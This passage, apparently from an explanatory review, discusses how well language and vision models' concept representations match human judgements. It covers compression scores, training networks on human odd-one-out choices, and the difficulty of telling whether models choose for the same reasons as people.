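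The distance between "robin" and "bird" is only one way to measure typicality. Asking a model directly might match human judgements better, as it did for similarity in Qwen2-VL. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion than Shani and colleagues. It found that the representations models formed while inferring a concept from context predicted human judgements well. The two studies used different representations and human data, so they don't directly contradict each other.

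Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do and lose meaning as a result. They base it on a score that adds the cost of a grouping to the spread within its groups:

$$L = \underbrace{\log_2 |X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c |c| \log_2 |c|}_{\text{cost in bits}} \;+\; \beta \cdot \underbrace{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} \|e_i - \bar{e}_c\|^2}_{\text{spread}}$$

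Here $|X|$ is the number of items, $|c|$ is the number in group $c$, $e_i$ is the position of item $i$ in the activation space and $\bar{e}_c$ is the average position in its group. With eight items, two groups of four take 1 bit and eight groups of one take 3. Finer groups need more bits but have less spread. The researchers set $\beta$ to 1, and the models' groupings always had a lower $L$ than the human categories, which means they were more efficient.

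This comparison seems to favour the models. K-means searches for groups with as little spread as possible, and spread is the second term of the score. The human data contain categories and ratings but no positions, so the spread of a human category has to be calculated from a model's activations. People did not form their categories to minimise spread in that space, so we would expect those categories to score worse even if the model had learned human concepts perfectly.

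To separate the two explanations, researchers could run k-means on positions fitted to human similarity judgements, such as the 66 dimensions, and compare the result with the human categories in the same space. If k-means scored better there too, the gap would reflect a difference between an algorithm's groups and everyday categories rather than between models and people. The weak match in typicality doesn't depend on this score, so it is better evidence that models and people differ.

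### Training networks on human choices

If networks don't arrange concepts as people do, researchers can try to train them to. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, did this for several vision networks:

1. They fitted a transformation of one large network's activations to the THINGS choices. This network, the teacher, predicted 61.7% of human choices in a test, where the ceiling was 66.67%.
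2. They used the teacher to sort a large collection of photographs into clusters, picked triplets from these clusters and recorded how likely the teacher was to make each choice.
3. They trained the other networks further, so that their similarities gave the same probabilities as the teacher's.

To test the result, the researchers collected new human choices for three kinds of triplet and scored each network by how often it matched the majority choice.

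| Kind of triplet | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Before this training, the networks were good at identifying the boundaries between categories, which is close to what image classifiers learn to do. They were much worse at relations between broad categories, where one of them scored 36.1%, barely above guessing. In that network, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the training, lizards were closer to other animals.

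Some scores are higher than the agreement among people, but this doesn't mean those networks are more humanlike than a person. If 62% of people give the majority answer on each triplet, the average person matches the majority 62% of the time, while a network that always gave the majority answer would score 100%. A network that scores 68.6% still misses the majority answer on almost a third of the triplets.

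The extra training also made the networks better at other tasks. When they learned new categories from a single labelled photograph of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. A more human arrangement can therefore be useful, but these networks didn't develop it from their original training. After the extra training, the networks were also more like each other, as we would expect since they all learned from the same teacher.

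Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the new triplets to two newer models that process both text and images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did about as well as the better vision networks had done before the extra training, or slightly better, but substantially worse than the networks that had received it. So learning from text and images together wasn't enough to close the gap.

### The same choice for different reasons

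Even perfect agreement in choices wouldn't show that people and networks use the same concepts. Suppose a person and a network both pick the odd one out from a strawberry, a tomato and a hammer. In the person's dimensions, the strawberry and the tomato each score 1.5 on "food". In the network's, they each score 1.5 on "red and round" instead. All other values are zero. The similarity between the strawberry and the tomato is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 in both cases, so the person and the network each have an 83% chance of choosing the hammer, and repeating the triplet wouldn't reveal the difference.

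To find real cases of this kind, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time from the fitted list and recalculated the probability of each choice. In the earlier example, removing "food" reduces the chance of choosing the fire engine from 72% to 19%, while removing "red" raises it to 85%, so "food" is the reason for the choice. They applied this test to 10 million triplets and found that people and VGG-16 often made the same choice based on very different dimensions. People's choices depended mostly on semantic dimensions, and the network's more on visual and mixed ones.

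This is a milder version of the colour shortcut in Li and Zhang's bird experiment, where the networks gave the right answer for a reason unrelated to birds. But the evidence is less direct, because Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions from a summary of the choices, not from the network itself. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the same test to find the main dimension behind each human choice, aiming to bring models closer to people's reasons as well as their answers.

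Fitting a network to human choices makes the reasons even harder to identify. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision networks to the THINGS choices by allowing any weighted mixture of each network's units. Several came close to the ceiling, and none was significantly better than the rest. These networks differed in architecture and training, so they can't all represent objects exactly as people do.

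The researchers then tested whether the method could find the right network when they knew the answer. They used one fitted network to generate artificial choices, with as much disagreement as there is among people. They refitted all 20 networks to these choices and checked whether the one that had generated them predicted them best. With 100,000 triplets, it did so less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, the figure stayed below 80%, and it fell to about 70% when they added ten more networks. Comparisons using real people's choices are harder still, because the human brain isn't among the candidates.

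Allowing less adjustment made the right network easier to identify but the predictions less accurate. High accuracy after a flexible fit therefore shows that a network contains enough information to predict people's choices, but not that it organises concepts as they do.

Avitan and Golan suggest using objects on which the candidate networks disagree. The strawberry, banana and fire engine would be a good choice, because a network that gives more weight to colour than to food will pair the strawberry with the fire engine rather than the banana.
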